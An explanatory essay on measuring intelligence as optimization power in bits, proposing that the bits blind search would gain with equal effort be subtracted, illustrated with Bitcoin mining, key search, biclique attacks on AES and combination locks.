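# Brute-force search as the zero point for measuring intelligence per unit of effort

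## Measuring optimization in bits, and the question of effort

Optimization power measures, in bits, how rare a result is among all possible results. A process has high optimization power if it consistently reaches outcomes that chance would almost never produce, and almost none if it does about as well as chance. The measure grew out of attempts to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to people, animals, machines and natural selection. One known gap is that it ignores how much effort the search took, so brute-force search, given enough time, scores as high as a brilliant searcher.

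One proposal for taking effort into account uses blind trial and error as the zero point. It estimates how many bits blind search would have gained with the same effort, then subtracts them from the searcher's total. The estimate is easy to make because blind search gains only about one bit each time its effort doubles. Blog posts and comment threads from 2008 onward discussed why such a correction is needed and why the more obvious one, dividing by effort, runs into trouble.

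### Counting outcomes

The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, a blog post of 13 September, gave a short version, and his *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), of 27 October, a fuller one. To apply it one needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best by the lights of whatever process one is measuring, ties allowed. One also needs a space of outcomes, meaning everything that could have happened, together with some rule for how much each part of the space counts. Where the possibilities are finite in number, plain counting will do. Take the outcome that the process in fact reached, collect every outcome that ranks as high or higher, and work out what share *p* of the whole space they make up. Then

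optimization power = log₂(1/*p*)

If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one reached, *p* is 1/1,000,000 and the optimization power is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. An outcome just inside the better half of the space scores one bit, and the worst possible outcome scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good.

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* worked through a toy puzzle with eight positions: one best, one second best, and six tied at the bottom. Reaching the best position scores log₂(8/1) = 3 bits, and reaching the second best scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The same commenter noticed that a single result can mislead, because a solver that nearly always reaches the best position may happen to miss it once. A fair score for the solver should therefore be an average over the results it can be expected to produce. This matters particularly for blind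 search, which gets good results only by luck.

Only the ranking enters the formula, so the bits don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the complaint that an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. A commenter there attributed this to the problem rather than the solver. If solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth 0.99 or more, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. To account for the size of the improvement, people have tried to build measures on utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes instead of ranks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviewed proposals of this kind and found none satisfactory.

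The figure also depends on how one counts the space, a problem that is harder to dismiss. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's October post gave the example of compressing the human genome by finding the shortest program that prints it. Searching among all programs under ten gigabytes, rather than all programs under one gigabyte, would probably make no difference to the difficulty. But if every program counts equally, the same discovery is worth about 72 billion more bits in the larger space, because the longer programs add to the total and none of them is as good. Every figure in bits therefore depends on a reference distribution, the distribution that a random draw from the space would follow.

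### Tries, blind search and black boxes

*How to measure optimisation power* quotes the LessWrong wiki, which explains a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to equal or beat. The opening post reasonably asks what a million random tries means. Here, a try is the examination and evaluation of one candidate, and it is the usual unit of search effort. Blind search tries candidates in an order that ignores both the results of earlier tries and any structure in the problem. It can be exhaustive search (also called brute force), which goes through the candidates until none remain, or random sampling, which draws them from the reference distribution.

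The effort mentioned in the wiki's explanation is that of an imaginary blind searcher. The formula doesn't include the number of tries the actual searcher made.

How far a real searcher can improve on blind search depends on what it can learn about the problem, and an exchange between Yudkowsky and a commenter named Toby shows how much this matters. Toby proposed two tasks for a program. The first is to output ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ, and the second is to output ten million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task (all ones and all zeros), so a solution counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so a solution to the second counts as fewer bits. Yet the second task plainly calls for intelligence, while the first can be solved with a few lines of code.

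Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because a human reader sees the short program at once and does not notice the work of inventing it. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester with hidden workings would find the first task harder, as the measurement in bits implies. He is describing a black-box problem, in which the searcher learns only by submitting candidates and reading their scores.

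A good rejoinder in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) is that the difficulty also depends on what the box returns. If it returns only "good" or "bad", the box that accepts fewer strings is harder to satisfy. If it returns a graded score, a searcher can use each score to choose the next candidate. For example, if the score is the number of neighbouring pairs that match, flipping every bit from some position onward affects only one pair. The searcher can therefore move along the string, keeping each flip that raises the score. This takes about ten million tries, whereas blind search would need a number of tries with some three million digits, even though the solution is equally rare in both cases.

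Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, generalized this objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's September post. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive one. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing the difficulty a person feels in solving a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could start it by pressing a button, but the machine still had to find its moves in every game. Legg still objected that Yudkowsky had offered bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could score very highly on an easy slope without being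 a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

Legg's objection seems right, at least against anyone who wants the score to track cleverness. Counting effort does not fully answer it. A simple hill-climber on a smooth slope gets its result with little work, so it would score well on any measure that rewards large results for little effort.

### When exhaustive search wins

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on these posts, objected in a comment on *Optimization* that if one leaves out the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, "the 'best' algorithm is usually an exhaustive search". For example, in a space of a million outcomes with a single best one, exhaustive search checks every outcome, returns the best and scores 19.9 bits. A searcher that understands the problem and finds the same outcome on its tenth try also scores 19.9 bits. No searcher can score higher, so exhaustive search ties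 for the highest score on any finite problem.

Tyler raised the objection again in 2012, quoting his own earlier words, and this time he got a substantive answer. The reply was that the measure already accounts for effort, because it is based on the outcome achieved. Exhaustive search wins only if the agent has unlimited time. For example, an AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something would achieve nothing and score zero if it spent the year on an exhaustive search it couldn't finish.

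Tyler largely conceded that point. He agreed that one can build time limits into the environment, but said somebody then has to specify them. Otherwise the metric is not well defined, because ten minutes of exhaustive search gets a different score from ten years of it. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, which includes the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it, so the problem arises only for someone who wants to score an algorithm in the abstract.

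That is consistent, and anyone worried about what a system might do to the world has good reason to count its hardware. But counting hardware makes the measure useless for telling good searching from a large budget, because the system's score goes up when its owner buys more machines. An early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had already asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. A later commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world more effectively than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

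### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky did not think that optimization power was the same thing as intelligence. He had heard a senior AI researcher suggest rating a system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but he thought this treated the use of resources as an achievement. In his September post, he had already proposed measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used. Intelligence on this view is efficient optimization, which is why he called evolution stupid by human standards even though no human engineer could build a butterfly.

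When Yudkowsky repeated the proposal in October, the economist Robin Hanson immediately objected. Hanson argued that dividing by the resources used makes little sense, and that Yudkowsky needed a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. With a production function, one can work out how much the output rises when a particular input increases slightly, which an overall ratio cannot show.

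In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, his answer of 29 October, Yudkowsky almost immediately gave up the idea of dividing optimization by resources. He called the division "very naive" and said he had included it just to have some measure of efficiency. He granted that if one mind gets twice the bits from twice the computing, the two minds need not be equally well designed. Later in the post he described his phrase about division as handwaving, meant to tell people to pay attention to resources.

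He was not persuaded that production functions would solve the problem, because taking a partial derivative still involves division, only with marginal quantities instead of totals. Division also suits interchangeable things, such as processor cycles, and much of what a mind uses and makes is not interchangeable. If someone writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, it is unclear how to measure the resources used. Economists use market prices for this, but somebody has to set the prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will value things badly.

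His other worry was about observing a mind from outside. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that a well-designed AI would balance its resources so that no small shift between tasks could improve its prospects. Suppose an observer sees a mind prefer two units of processor to one unit of memory. Memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be twice as bad at using processors as at using memory. The observer cannot tell which without already knowing how smart the mind is.

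A simpler fix, counting bits per second, also fails. Richard Kennaway suggested it in a 2012 comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, but immediately noted that the score would be proportional to clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

### Random selection as the base case

Yudkowsky still wanted resources to count somehow, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers. He wrote that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. But he saw that this kind of argument only ranks searchers that have the same resources, without putting a number on any of them. He allowed that he might have to be content with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a searcher that reaches 30 bits in an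 hour ranks above one that reaches 25 bits in an hour on the same problem, but it can't be ranked against one that reaches 35 bits in a day. The comparison Yudkowsky cared about, between engineers and evolution, is even harder, because nobody can give engineers that much time and that many experiments and wait for the result.

A numerical measure would need a fixed zero point, and the post comes close to naming one. Yudkowsky wrote that some spaces are easier to search than others, but that how easy depends on who is searching. In a smoothly sloping space, natural selection moves down in small steps, while a human looks at the first and second derivatives and jumps. He concluded that there is no absolute easiness unless one talks about simple random selection, "which I take as my base case".

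The baseline idea begins here, but it is not yet a worked-out measure. Yudkowsky used random selection to measure how rare an outcome is. He did not ask how well random selection would have done with the searcher's own budget, and he gave no rule for subtracting that amount from the score.

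## Searching for hashes and keys: why each doubling of effort gains one bit

Bitcoin mining is blind search on an enormous scale. A miner collects recent payments into a block and runs a summary of the block through a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. The network accepts the block only if this number, the hash, falls below a target. Otherwise, the miner changes a counter in the block and hashes again. Even the smallest change produces an unrelated number, so a failed try doesn't help the miner find a lower hash. As far as anyone knows, miners can't do better than keep trying, so mining is a convenient example for working out how many bits blind search gains from extra effort.

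### The lowest of N hashes

Suppose a miner wants the lowest hash possible. If we rescale the hashes to lie between 0 and 1, each one behaves like a random number drawn evenly from that interval. The share of all hashes at or below a given value then equals that value, so a thousandth of them are at or below 0.001. If M is the lowest hash after N tries, the optimization power is therefore log₂(1/M).

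N random points cut the interval into N + 1 gaps with the same average length, and M is the length of the first gap, so its expected value is 1/(N + 1). This suggests the rule, because doubling the tries roughly halves the expected M, and halving M adds one bit. The expected number of bits is somewhat higher than the logarithm of the expected M would give, because a lucky low hash adds more to the score than an unlucky high one takes away.

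The exact figure takes a few more lines. The quantity ln(1/M) exceeds a given value *t* whenever at least one of the N hashes lies below e^(−*t*), which happens with probability 1 − (1 − e^(−*t*))^N. Integrating this probability over all *t* gives the expected value:

E[ln(1/M)] = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−*t*))^N] d*t*

Substituting *u* = 1 − e^(−*t*) turns the integral into a sum:

∫₀¹ (1 − *u*^N)/(1 − *u*) d*u* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *u* + *u*² + … + *u*^(N−1)) d*u* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

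Mathematicians call this sum the N-th harmonic number, H_N. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits:

expected optimization power of blind search = H_N / ln 2 ≈ log₂ N + 0.83

| Tries (N) | Expected lowest hash | log₂ N | Expected optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 9.97 | 10.80 |
| 2,000 | 1/2,001 | 10.97 | 11.80 |

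Going from N tries to 2N adds the terms from 1/(N + 1) to 1/(2N) to the harmonic sum. As N grows, the sum of these terms approaches ln 2, which corresponds to exactly one bit. The first doubling, from one try to two, gains only 0.72 bits, but the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 gains 0.9996.

The extra 0.83 bits stays the same for any large N, so it hardly matters when a searcher beats log₂ N by thirty bits but matters a good deal when the margin is only one or two. Luck matters even more, because the standard deviation of a blind searcher's score is about 1.85 bits however many tries it makes (beyond the first few). The chance of beating log₂ N by *k* bits or more is about 1 in 2^*k*. A miner who computes 1,000 hashes usually ends up near 10 bits, but about one such run in a thousand reaches 20.

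### Bitcoin's difficulty in bits

Real miners stop at the first hash below the target, and a hash far below it earns them nothing extra. All hashes below the target therefore tie for best, so the optimization power of a block is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of hashes below the target.

Bitcoin's "difficulty" is how many times harder the current target is to hit than the easiest one allowed. About one hash in 2^32 meets that easiest target. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), which draws on the site's own connection to the network, gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion starting 27 November 2026. Multiplying by 2^32 gives about 6.2 × 10^23 hashes for the average block, or 2^79.04, so each new block represents about 79 bits of optimization.

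The network's speed provides a check. According to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, miners together averaged 1,033 billion billion hashes a second over the week to 23 November. The network aims for one block every ten minutes, and at that speed miners would also compute about 2^79 hashes in that time.

Large changes in effort look small on this scale. Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell from a peak of 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion by mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). This was a serious slump for the mining industry, but it removed only 0.32 bits per block. Bitcoin started in 2009 with a difficulty of 1, or 32 bits per block, and miners have since had to multiply their effort by 145 trillion to add 47 bits.

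Mining also shows that past failures don't help a blind searcher. In late November 2026 miners went 98 minutes and 19 seconds without finding a block, the longest gap since July according to the newsletter *500 Days to Block 1,050,000* (2026). Chance alone can explain the gap. If blocks arrive at random every ten minutes on average, about one wait in 19,000 lasts that long, and with 144 blocks a day such a wait should occur roughly every four months. Miners who have failed for an hour should still expect to wait another ten minutes.

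### Finding one key

Searching for a secret key is also all or nothing, but usually only one candidate works. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, and anyone with the same key can unscramble it. An attacker who has one message and its scrambled version can test any key by scrambling the message with it and checking whether the result matches. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one place gives a result just as useless as a key that is wrong everywhere.

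If an attacker works through a list of all N possible keys, the right one is equally likely to be in any position, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average. An attacker who draws keys at random and keeps no record of them has a 1/N chance of success each time, so the average is N tries. Keeping no record therefore roughly doubles the average number of tries, a difference of about one bit.

Adding one bit to the length of the key doubles N, and so doubles the work. DES, the former American encryption standard, has 56-bit keys. If the Bitcoin network could test keys as fast as it computes hashes, it would run through all the DES keys in about 70 microseconds. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard that replaced DES, has keys of at least 128 bits. Running through all 2^128 keys of the shortest version at the same speed would take about ten billion years. (These are times for ordinary computers.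 Quantum search follows a different rule, gaining two bits for each doubling.)

The rule needs careful wording for an all-or-nothing goal like finding a key. Suppose an attacker tries 2^20 keys, about a million, against a 40-bit key. The attacker scores 40 bits for finding the key and zero otherwise, and the chance of finding it is about one in a million, so the average score is only 0.00004 bits. The same number of tries would score 20.8 bits on finding a low hash. With an all-or-nothing goal, each doubling lets the attacker search for a key one bit longer with the same chance of success, but it does not add one bit to the average score. This is why cryptographers compare the effort needed to reach the same result, which usually makes sense whenever partial success is worth nothing.

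### What a bit is worth

Each doubling of effort gains the same number of bits, but it may not improve the result by the same amount. The improvement depends on how quality varies among the candidates.

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 1,000 candidates is then about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times more effort adds ten bits but only 1.6 standard deviations. For example, if men's heights followed the curve exactly with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the tallest of a thousand men would be about 23 centimetres above average, and the tallest of a million about 34. The gain from each doubling also shrinks, from about 0.19 standard deviations at 1,000 candidates to about 0.14 at a million.

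Returns shrink much faster if quality has a ceiling. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 candidates averages 0.999, and each further doubling of the number of candidates halves the remaining distance to 1.

A heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few candidates are worth far more than the rest, gives the opposite result. Suppose every candidate is worth at least 1, and the share worth more than *x* is 1/*x*². The average candidate is worth 2, the best of 1,000 about 56, and the best of a million about 1,770. Each doubling of the number of candidates raises the value of the best one by about 41%. Start-up investments may be distributed more like this than like heights, which would give someone choosing among them a much better reason to keep searching.

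Someone who draws many answers from a language model and keeps the best one therefore has to find out how the quality of the answers varies before they can work out the benefit from the bits.

The rule also stops holding when the searcher runs out of outcomes to try. In a space of a million outcomes with no ties, the best outcome scores 19.93 bits. A searcher who has examined half of them without repeats has an even chance of having found the best one, and averages about 19.2 bits. Examining the other half raises the average by about 0.73 bits, and further effort adds nothing. Bitcoin miners are far from this limit, since their hashes are 256 bits long and a block needs only about 79 of those bits.

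### The zero point of cryptography

Cryptographers have long judged attacks by comparing them with brute-force search. A cipher has 128-bit security, for example, if the best known attack takes about as much work as trying 2^128 keys. The cipher's designers can't prevent anyone from trying every key, so an attack counts as a break only if it takes less work than that.

This convention can surprise outsiders. In August 2011 The Register (2011) ran a story about AES with the word "broken" in its headline. After outraged readers complained, the editors added a note explaining that in cryptography any attack faster than brute force breaks a cipher. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) described the attack, which was the first to recover the key of the full AES-128 (the version with 128-bit keys) faster than exhaustive search. It needs about 2^126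 computations, which would take the Bitcoin network about three billion years.

The attack builds on an older trick called meeting in the middle. Suppose someone encrypts a message twice with DES, using two separate 56-bit keys. Exhaustive search has to try 2^112 pairs of keys. But an attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message with every possible first key, store the results, then decrypt the ciphertext with every possible second key and look for matches. This takes about 2^57 operations, a saving of 55 bits, although it needs enormous memory. It works because each half of the calculation depends on only one of the two keys.

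AES doesn't divide so neatly. It scrambles a message in ten rounds, and every round uses material derived from the whole key. Bogdanov and colleagues found a way to share part of the work between keys anyway:

1. They sort the 2^128 keys into 2^112 groups. Each group is a grid of 256 by 256 keys, and the keys in it differ from one another only in a few bytes.
2. For each group they build a structure called a biclique across the last three rounds. It consists of 256 intermediate states and 256 scrambled messages, arranged so that each of the 65,536 keys in the group leads from one particular state to one particular scrambled message. The differences between the keys don't interfere with one another in these rounds, so building the whole structure takes only about 512 computations of the three rounds.
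3. They have the holder of the secret key unscramble the 256 messages.
4. They check which of the group's keys, if any, connects an unscrambled message to the right state through the first seven rounds. For this they calculate forwards from the message and backwards from the state until the two calculations meet at a single byte. They store the results for a few hundred keys, and for all the others redo only the parts that change.

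Most of the cost of AES lies in its S-boxes, small tables that replace one byte with another. Testing a key in the ordinary way takes 200 S-box lookups, while the shortcut takes 55. Testing all 65,536 keys in a group therefore costs as much as about 2^14.14 ordinary tests. Building the biclique and checking false matches add a little more, and multiplying by the 2^112 groups gives a total of 2^126.18. (The summary of the work gives 2^126.1.)

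Exhaustive search through all the keys takes 2^128 tries, so the biclique attack saves 1.82 bits, which makes it about 3.5 times faster. The factor is the same for the average case, because exhaustive search finds the key after 2^127 tries on average and the biclique attack also finds it about halfway through.

Bogdanov and colleagues joked about the size of their result in the slides for their talk, offering an alternative title about why one might want to rename AES-128 as AES-126. They also wrote that the attack does not threaten the practical use of AES in any way.

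### Twelve years of improvements

Cryptographers have since improved the attack only slightly. Tao and Wu's *Improving the Biclique Cryptanalysis of AES* (2015) used larger grids of keys to reuse more stored work. De Carvalho and Kowada's *Revisiting the Biclique Attack on the AES* (2023) introduced software to help find better bicliques and reduced the effort to 2^125.90. It also improved a variant that needs only one message and its encrypted version.

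| Attack on AES-128 | Computations | Messages needed | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2011 | 2^126.18 | 2^88 | 1.82 |
| Tao and Wu, 2015 | 2^126.01 | 2^72 | 1.99 |
| de Carvalho and Kowada, 2023 | 2^125.90 | 2^88 | 2.10 |
| de Carvalho and Kowada, 2023, single message | 2^126.69 | 1 | 1.31 |

From 2011 to 2023, the best result using a similar number of messages improved by about 0.28 bits. The second decimal is slightly uncertain, since Tao and Wu put the complexity of the original attack at 2^126.21 in their comparison.

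Whether even these savings count as better searching depends on how effort is measured. De Carvalho and Kowada point out that the biclique attack still tests every key, which makes it an optimized form of exhaustive search. It saves about two bits if effort means computation, because each try takes less computation, but it saves nothing if effort means the number of candidates tried. Both are legitimate measures of different things. Counting tries shows whether the attacker knows where to look. The inventors of the biclique attack found a faster way to test every key, but they don't know where to look.

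The headline figure also leaves out the number of messages an attack needs. Ordinary exhaustive search needs one or two messages with their scrambled versions, while the original biclique attack needs the holder of the key to unscramble up to 2^88 messages of the attacker's choice. *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES* (2015) includes an attack that takes only 2^125.56 AES operations, but it requires the full codebook, which is all 2^128 possible messages with their scrambled versions. Producing the codebook takes as many AES operations as trying every key, so the saving disappears if that work is counted.

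The single-message variant avoids this problem. It saves less, 1.31 bits, but this is probably the fairest figure for how far people can beat exhaustive search on AES-128, because the attack needs nothing that exhaustive search doesn't also need.

Engineers can speed up exhaustive search too. In *Better than Brute-Force*, Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues (2012) designed hardware for a biclique attack and compared it with hardware for an optimized brute-force attack. The zero point has to be a well-optimized blind search, because an attack could look good merely by comparison with a careless implementation.

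### Ciphers with larger breaks

A small saving like the one on AES-128 means the cipher behaves almost like a black box. The saving can be much larger when a cipher has a more useful weakness.

FUTURE, a cipher published in 2022 for small devices, also has a 128-bit key. De Carvalho and Kowada (2026), in *Improved Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Lightweight Cipher FUTURE*, recovered the key with 2^124.38 computations, a saving of 3.6 bits. They also list a 2024 attack by Xu and colleagues that takes only 2^112, which is 16 bits below exhaustive search, or 65,536 times faster. It is an integral attack, which tracks how carefully chosen sets of messages behave as a whole as they pass through the cipher. This attack also needs the full codebook. FUTURE works on shorter blocks than AES, so its codebook has only 2^64 entries, and collecting them takes far less work than the attack itself. But an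 attacker who has the full codebook can already read everything encrypted with that key, so the result is more useful for judging the cipher's design than the danger to its users. With half the codebook, the best attack they list takes 2^123.7.

What the attacker is allowed to do can change the figure even more. In 2009 Biryukov and Khovratovich described an attack on AES-256, the version with 256-bit keys, that works for every key and takes 2^99.5 computations, more than 156 bits below exhaustive search. But the attacker needs messages encrypted under several keys related in a way the attacker chose, and a well-designed system doesn't allow this. Against a single unknown key, the best attacks on AES-256 save only about two bits.

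A recently proposed attack on AES-128 would save more effort than any of those above on that cipher, if it worked. *Black Box Cryptanalysis of AES128* (2026) proposes scrambling a known message repeatedly, using each result as the next key. The first key is the scrambled message whose key the attacker wants to find. If the sequence ever returns to that starting point, the value just before it is a working key. The paper proposes testing about a thousand candidate lengths for this cycle. Most are far too long to go through step by step, so the attack would jump ahead using "fast powering".

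This claim has two problems. First, fast powering works for multiplication because squaring a number takes one step. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for a cipher treated as a black box, so going a billion steps ahead takes a billion operations. Second, if AES behaves like a random function here, the chance that the sequence ever returns to its starting point is about 1 in 2^64. The claim deserves little weight unless someone answers both objections.

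The simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout a message, is the oldest and most lopsided example. It has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or about 2^88, possible keys. That is far more than DES has, and trying them all at the Bitcoin network's rate would take several days. Yet people solve these ciphers with a pencil as newspaper puzzles. They guess that the most common symbol stands for E, look for short words, and correct their guesses as they go. A key with twenty letters right produces mostly readable text, so each guess helps with the next one, and the solver needs to try only a tiny fraction of the keys. This method doesn't work on AES, because a key with even one of its 128 bits wrong produces gibberish.

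## Subtracting what blind search would have achieved

Cryptographers judge an attack by how much work it saves over brute force, and the same comparison works for any search in which someone can count the tries. Take the optimization power that the searcher reached, and subtract the optimization power that blind search would reach on average with the same effort. The remainder is the number of bits beyond the baseline. If a searcher makes *n* tries and ends with an outcome that only a share *p* of the space can match or beat, then

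bits beyond the baseline = log₂(1/*p*) − log₂ *n*

(For simplicity, this leaves out the extra 0.83 bits that blind search averages when results are graded.)

Exhaustive search no longer ties for the highest score. In a space of a million outcomes with a single best one, a searcher that finds the best on its tenth try scores 19.9 − 3.3 = 16.6 bits. Exhaustive search finds it too, but if it checks all million outcomes it scores 19.9 − 19.9 = 0.

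### Equal effort or equal results

A searcher can be compared with blind search at equal effort or at equal result. The equal-effort score gives both the same number of tries and compares their chances of reaching a target. If *q* is the searcher's chance and *b* is blind search's chance, the score is log₂(*q*/*b*). The equal-result score compares the effort each needs to reach the target. It is log₂ of the speed-up, which is blind search's expected effort divided by the searcher's effort. Active information, a measure from the dispute over evolution, is an equal-effort score, and the K measure for living cells is an equal-result score.

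The two scores agree when the target is rare and the searcher is reliable. If the target makes up a share *p* of the space, random sampling hits it about once in 1/*p* tries, so its chance of success within *n* tries is roughly *np* when *np* is small. A searcher that always succeeds on its *n*-th try is therefore about 1/(*np*) times as likely to succeed within *n* tries as blind search. It is also about 1/(*np*) times as fast, since random sampling needs about 1/*p* tries. The formula above is the logarithm of this number.

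They can differ widely when the searcher is unreliable. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes, and someone has a tip about which one, which is right half the time. If each searcher may open only one box, the person with the tip has a 1/2 chance of finding the prize and a blind searcher has a 1/1,024 chance, so the tip is worth 9 bits. But if the person must keep going until they find the prize, they have to open about 512 more boxes on average when the tip is wrong. Their overall average is then 257 boxes, compared with 512.5 for exhaustive search, so the speed-up is only about 2, or one bit.

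Both figures are correct. The 9-bit figure is the relevant one for a searcher who can abandon a bad tip and look for a different prize. If the searcher needs this particular prize, the tip provides only one bit of help, because the long searches after bad tips dominate the average.

The equal-effort score also depends on how many tries the rules allow. With 1,024 tries, everyone is certain to find the prize, so even a searcher who always opens the right box first would score zero.

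### Two minds and a butterfly

When Yudkowsky gave up on dividing by resources, he compared a mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Division gives both the same score, 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected the second was better designed.

He did not try subtracting what blind search would have achieved, but his figures are enough to do it if we assume a number of operations for examining each candidate.

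| Operations per try | First mind: baseline | Bits beyond | Second mind: baseline | Bits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 0.1 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 | 10.1 | 30.9 | 49.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 59.1 |

If a try takes one operation, the first mind does no better than blind search, while blind search would need about 600 billion times as much effort to match the second. Almost nothing can be evaluated in a single operation, so the lower rows are more realistic, and both minds score higher in them. The gap between the minds is still 39 bits in every row, because the second mind reached 40 bits more and its doubled effort raises its baseline by one bit. An error in the number of operations per try shifts both scores by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison as long as both minds work on the same problem and their tries take the same number of operations.

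Subtraction can also rank pairs that Yudkowsky's partial ordering could not, such as a searcher that reaches 30 bits in an hour and one that reaches 35 bits in a day. If both examine candidates at the same rate, the second makes 24 times as many tries, which raises its baseline by 4.6 bits. Because it reached 5 bits more, its score after subtraction is 0.4 bits higher.

This ranking is less reliable than one between searchers with equal budgets. A commenter answering Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knows what either of his two minds would do with the other's resources. The one that searched for an hour might reach 50 bits if it ran all day, or it might never get past 30.

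Yudkowsky's figure for evolution was 10⁴⁴ experiments. Blind search on that scale would reach about 146 bits, enough to specify a DNA sequence 73 letters long. Natural selection should get credit only for what it achieved beyond that. An engineer who tests a thousand prototypes has a baseline of 10 bits. If evolution and the engineer both produced designs worth 200 bits, evolution would score 54 and the engineer 190. Nobody can do this calculation for a real butterfly, because nobody knows what share of possible arrangements of matter would be at least as good at being a butterfly.

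### How a searcher gets ahead

A lock with four dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10,000 combinations. If the lock is well made, a thief can only try them one by one. But suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The thief can then solve one dial at a time, which takes at most 10 tries per dial, or 40 in total. Exhaustive search needs up to 10,000, so the thief is 250 times faster and scores about 8 bits beyond the baseline.

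The thief gains these bits because each failed try on the bad lock rules out more combinations. A wrong combination on the good lock rules out only itself, while finding that the bad lock's first dial is not at 0 rules out all thousand combinations that start with 0. The advantage grows quickly with the number of dials. With eight dials, exhaustive search needs up to 100 million tries and the thief needs 80, which gives a score of about 20 bits.

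A cleverer thief could do better still if several dials can click at once and he can tell which ones did. He could set all four to 0, then all four to 1, and so on, and he would know the whole combination after at most 10 tries, which is worth another two bits.

The score therefore depends on the lock as well as the thief. No thief, however clever, can score above zero on average against a well-made lock with a random combination, while a fairly dim one can score 8 bits against the bad lock. Legg's objection about smooth slopes still applies after the subtraction, so thieves can be compared only if they are given the same locks.

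### Worse than blind

A searcher scores below zero if blind search would have done better with the same effort. This can happen when the searcher repeats tries. For example, an attacker who draws keys at random without keeping a record scores about a bit lower than exhaustive search.

A mistaken belief about the problem can lower the score much more. Suppose a hill-climber takes a million tries to climb a small hill and ends at a peak that one outcome in a thousand equals or beats. It has reached 10 bits where blind search would have reached about 20, so it scores −10. The lowest possible score after *n* tries is −log₂ *n*, which a searcher gets if it ends with the worst possible outcome.

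The equal-effort score has no such floor. Suppose a thief is sure that the owner of a four-digit lock used a birthday, and tries only dates. If the combination is 7391, he will never open it. His chance of success is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That score is too harsh for a strategy that works well on many real locks, so it is better to average the thief's chances over many locks before taking the logarithm.

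If every possible assignment of scores to candidates were equally likely, no searcher could beat exhaustive search on average. Computer scientists call this result the no-free-lunch theorem. A searcher does better than exhaustive search only because its assumptions fit the problems it is given, and the same assumptions will make it do worse on some others.

### Faster hardware and the meaning of a try

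Subtracting the blind-search baseline gives a sensible score for the sped-up desk calculator that Richard Kennaway imagined in a comment on MinibearRex's post. If the calculator searched blindly, running it a billion times faster would gain it about 30 bits, but the baseline would rise by the same amount, so its score would stay at zero.

The subtraction works only if blind search also runs on the faster machine. Someone who compared the fast calculator with blind search on an ordinary calculator would credit the fast one with 30 bits for speed alone. Counting effort in tries or operations instead of seconds avoids this mistake.

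Faster hardware can raise or lower the score of a searcher that isn't blind. The score rises if the searcher gains more than one bit from each doubling of effort. A hill-climber stuck on a peak gains nothing from further doublings, so its score drops by one bit each time.

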